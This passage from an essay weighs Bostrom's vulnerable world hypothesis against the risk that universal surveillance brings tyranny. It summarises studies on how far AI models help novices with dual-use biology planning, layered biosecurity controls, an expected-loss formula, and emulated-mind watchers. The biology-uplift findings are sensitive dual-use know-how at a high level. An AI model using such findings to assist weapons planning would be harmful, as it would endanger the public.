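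A good map would also guide attackers. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told an interviewer that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview worked out a design. The bomb still needed plutonium, which governments control, but a black ball by definition needs nothing so scarce.

### Whether defenses can keep pace

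Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under today's weak policing and global governance. He sees the two as ends of a range. For most of his life he implicitly believed the friendly version, but he now takes the vulnerable one seriously.

He points out that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems respond. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building rules. Better vaccines, air filters and outbreak detection could likewise make some future weapon survivable. Bostrom allows for this, since he counts a vulnerability as closed once people can stop the damage at reasonable cost.

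An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defense has to reach nearly everybody. If a weapon and its remedy are invented on the same day, but the weapon takes a month to make and the remedy takes a year to distribute, the world is exposed for eleven months. Nielsen notes that markets also tend to supply too little protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. He suggests new financial instruments and taxes on harmful technologies, though he has no complete solution. There may be no adequate defense against nuclear explosions.

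The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence that the world is friendly. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so someone who understood the chemistry might be able to burn much of the planet with a little oxygen and a strong spark. He has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example need not be exact to show how a civilization could be vulnerable for thousands of years without suspecting it.

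### Does AI make a biological attack easier?

Many people expect the first Type-1 vulnerability to come from biology, and there is now some evidence on whether AI is bringing it closer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for making a virus. About half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. A later analysis of all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

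The need for hands-on skill may be a weaker barrier than the trial suggested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many people had failed at a planning step done entirely on a computer, where the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as ready for one hands-on task, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find that AI helps more.

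AI was already a large help to novices on work done only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one kind of sensitive laboratory work.

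None of these results measures the chance of an attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses how far such tests are from estimating it. The results do suggest that the expertise barrier is falling faster for planning than for practical work. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn security specialists against relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

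### Controls aimed at the likeliest dangers

An attacker who still needs a laboratory, equipment and suppliers gives a government something to control without watching everybody. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures of this kind:

- tracking key materials and equipment, and monitoring scientists inside laboratories;
- making biotechnology suppliers check who their customers are, and having a few closely supervised companies supply synthetic DNA;
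- background checks for people in certain laboratories, and better systems for whistleblowers;
- higher safety standards worldwide, and a stronger treaty and taboo against biological weapons;
- funding bodies that consider how a result might help a future terrorist;
- more money for outbreak monitoring, public health and air filtration.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defense. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state's weapons program mostly has to be deterred. Watchers would not help much against a state program either.

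Three layers of protection that each stopped 90 percent of attackers and failed independently would together stop 99.9 percent, more than a force of watchers that catches 99 percent. Real layers would not be independent, because a trained insider with a clean record might pass all three. But a government could watch insiders closely without watching anybody else. Assigning a human officer to watch each of a million laboratory workers for 40 hours a week would cost about $50 billion a year, less than a twentieth of Bostrom's figure of $1.12 trillion for monitoring the world.

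Bostrom warns that these measures cover only some scenarios and might protect only for a while. Attackers can look for countries with lax rules, and existing rules focus on germ samples even though information is increasingly the greater danger. The measures also would not stop a kitchen-sink bomb. They are well suited to the danger that experts can currently see, but poorly suited to an unforeseen one like Nielsen's magnesium planet.

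### Monitoring by consent

Universal monitoring also seems unlikely to come about democratically, because each person would have to accept daily intrusion in return for protection from an event that would probably never reach them. The record on nuclear weapons is discouraging. For decades, both superpowers accepted the risk that an accident or a crisis would annihilate them. They could have greatly reduced that risk, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, by scrapping most of their warheads, but they managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom does mention one success, the Montreal Protocol on ozone depletion.

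He adds that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose a system on everyone else in an emergency. This would solve the problem of countries that refuse, but it is much more dangerous than a system adopted by consent. Anyone assessing the risk of tyranny should consider the system that is likely to be built.

### The comparison as a formula

The disagreement is easier to follow as a comparison of expected losses, although neither Bostrom nor his critics write it this way. Universal monitoring is worth having if

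p × s × D > q × T + C

The terms are as follows:

- p is the chance that a Type-1 vulnerability opens.
- s is the share of the resulting harm that universal monitoring would prevent beyond what narrower measures prevent. If narrower measures alone prevent 60 percent and monitoring raises this to 90 percent, s is 30 percent.
- D is the loss from devastation.
- q is the amount that monitoring adds to the chance of lasting tyranny.
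- T is the loss from that tyranny.
- C is everything else, including money, lost privacy and harm to the watchers.

Ignoring C, the largest acceptable q is p × s × D / T. Suppose p is 10 percent and s is one half. If tyranny is as bad as devastation, monitoring is worth having as long as it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If tyranny is three times as bad, the limit is about 1.7 points.

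| p | s | Largest acceptable q if T = D | Largest acceptable q if T = 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | one half | 25 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 percent | one half | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 percent | one tenth | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| 1 percent | one half | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

Existing guesses about the risk of tyranny fall on both sides of these limits. 80,000 Hours treats 1 percent as a ceiling on that risk for the next century. If monitoring tripled the risk from 1 percent to 3 percent, q would be 2 percentage points, which is acceptable in the second row if T equals D but not if T is three times D.

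Caplan's figures are much less favorable. If monitoring needed a single world government, q would be about 25 points on those figures. With s at one half and T equal to D, p would have to exceed 50 percent to justify the system. If T were three times D, the system would not be justified even if a vulnerability were certain. Caplan's figures cover a thousand years, so p has to cover the same period. Somebody who thinks a black ball is nearly certain in that time could still accept the trade when T equals D.

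The value of s depends heavily on the weapon. Watchers who stop 99 percent of plotters would prevent most of the harm if each plotter could destroy one city, but almost none if a single success could kill billions. If both kinds of weapon were equally likely, s could hardly exceed one half, even before subtracting the harm that narrower measures would prevent.

### Is tyranny worse than devastation?

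Devastation in Bostrom's sense leaves most people alive. The death of 15 percent of humanity would be more than twice the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. But the remaining 6.8 billion people, about as many as were alive in 2009, could rebuild. A tyranny might never end, and it would be designed to prevent recovery.

A crude calculation shows how much the duration of a tyranny matters. If 1.2 billion people die in an attack and each loses 40 years, the loss is 48 billion years of life. If tyranny makes life 10 percent worse for eight billion people, the loss is equivalent to 0.8 billion years of life each year. The two losses are equal after 60 years, and after 180 years tyranny is three times as bad. Counting the hunger and disorder after a devastating attack would lengthen both periods, and counting killings by the regime would shorten them.

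T might be smaller than D for several reasons. The weapon might kill everybody, leaving no one to recover. The vulnerability might stay open, and each rebuilt civilization would face it again, as in the pessimistic version of the easy-nukes story. Tyranny might not last, since most totalitarian governments of the twentieth century softened or fell within a few decades. Devastation could also lead to tyranny, because frightened survivors would probably accept whatever surveillance their rulers proposed. In that case part of T belongs in D.

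### Building the system before it is needed

A new weapon might give only hours or days of warning, and political agreement on a monitoring system might take even longer than building one. Bostrom notes that a clear warning could even come after the system is needed, if people deny the danger or officials cannot explain it without revealing how to cause it.

Bostrom calls the danger of a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning about compulsory cameras in homes that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and someone acting out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence could eventually use them against the public.

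The longer a standby system is kept, the greater the risk that somebody uses it for lasting repression. If the chance is one in a thousand each year, it reaches about 5 percent after 50 years. That would use up the whole margin in the main illustration with T equal to D, even if no black ball had appeared. When the danger may be centuries away, a standby system isn't worth the risk unless its safeguards are very good.

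Bostrom's best reply is that doing nothing also carries a risk of tyranny. A careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a crisis. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a vulnerability opens, a 50 percent chance that governments then rush to build a surveillance system, and a 40 percent chance that such a system leads to lasting tyranny. Waiting then carries a 2 percent risk of tyranny. If the careful system carries a 3 percent risk, the added risk, q, is only 1 point, which is within both limits for the main illustration.

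The reply works only if the careful system replaces the hurried one. In a panic, a government might instead extend the system it already had and drop the safeguards. Bostrom also concedes that even a well-run system might inspire others to build systems without its protections. A government that wanted to watch its people for worse reasons could make the same argument, much as firms excuse mistreating digital minds by pointing to less scrupulous rivals.

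Nielsen doubts that the benefit of Bostrom's system outweighs the harm, but he would like researchers to look for "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a system would have very strong guarantees, not all of them mathematical, that it suppresses catastrophic acts and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He is surprised that Apple seems to have done little harm with its information about him, though it holds far more than the Stasi held about most citizens. Part of the reason is surely that Apple, unlike the Stasi, has no power to arrest people.

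Governments could make some preparations without building a surveillance system that someone could switch on. They could write the list of offenses, choose the independent bodies that would have to approve a system, and test prototypes on volunteers without putting a sensor in anyone's home. If a black ball appeared, they would need years longer to begin surveillance than if they had a complete system on standby, but they would still be years ahead of a government that had done nothing.

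### What emulated watchers change

Emulations would probably raise p. Shulman expects an emulation economy to grow extremely fast, and faster research would mean drawing balls from the urn faster. Emulated plotters would also add to the people who might use a black ball. Watchers could offset some of this by enforcing bans on dangerous research.

Emulated watchers would raise s, the share of harm prevented, if the alternative were human officers, who are too few to watch everybody. They would add less if AI monitors are already at work when the first emulation arrives, as seems likely. If narrower measures and AI monitors together prevented 80 percent of the harm and emulated watchers raised this to 85 percent, the s for emulated watchers alone would be 5 percent. If the chance of disaster, p, were 10 percent and tyranny were as bad as the disaster (T = D), emulated watchers would be worth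 adding only if they increased the chance of tyranny by less than half a percentage point.

D might fall a little because a germ cannot infect an emulation, so part of civilization could survive a pandemic in data centers if people or machines kept the power on. A weapon that attacked computers would have the opposite effect.

The effect on q depends on who controls the template. A template that refused to report peaceful meetings could make abuse harder, while an obedient one would remove the reluctant officers who have limited past regimes. Emulations would also change the standby problem, because a government could keep one saved mind and borrow chips from other work when it needed billions of watchers. It would not need a recruitment drive, which could alert the public, or recruits, who could refuse. It would still have to put sensors around everybody, so the sensors are the part of a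 standby system that most needs independent control.

T would rise because copies that do not age or change their minds could prolong a tyranny, and because its victims could include emulations. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which rulers who no longer need their people's labor or obedience kill much of the population, though he thinks the wealth from automation would usually weaken the motive.

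Emulated watchers may change C the most. Some of Bostrom's other costs could be negative, since a system that nearly eliminated ordinary crime might save more than the $140 per person it cost. Deleting the watchers would add a different kind of cost. In the main illustration, monitoring saves 5 percent of D, or an expected 60 million lives if D is the death of 1.2 billion people. Resetting eight billion watchers every hour would mean about 3,500 trillion deletions over 50 years. These would outweigh the 60 million lives saved if each deletion were more than about one sixty-millionth as bad as a death.

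Anyone who saw even a one-in-a-million chance that a reset is as bad as a death would therefore have to reject one-to-one watching on these numbers, whatever they thought about tyranny. But many people distrust arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers, and the watchers' good hours ought to count in favor of running them. An operator could also reset the watchers daily instead of hourly, which would cut the deletions by a factor of 24 but give each watcher more time to drift.
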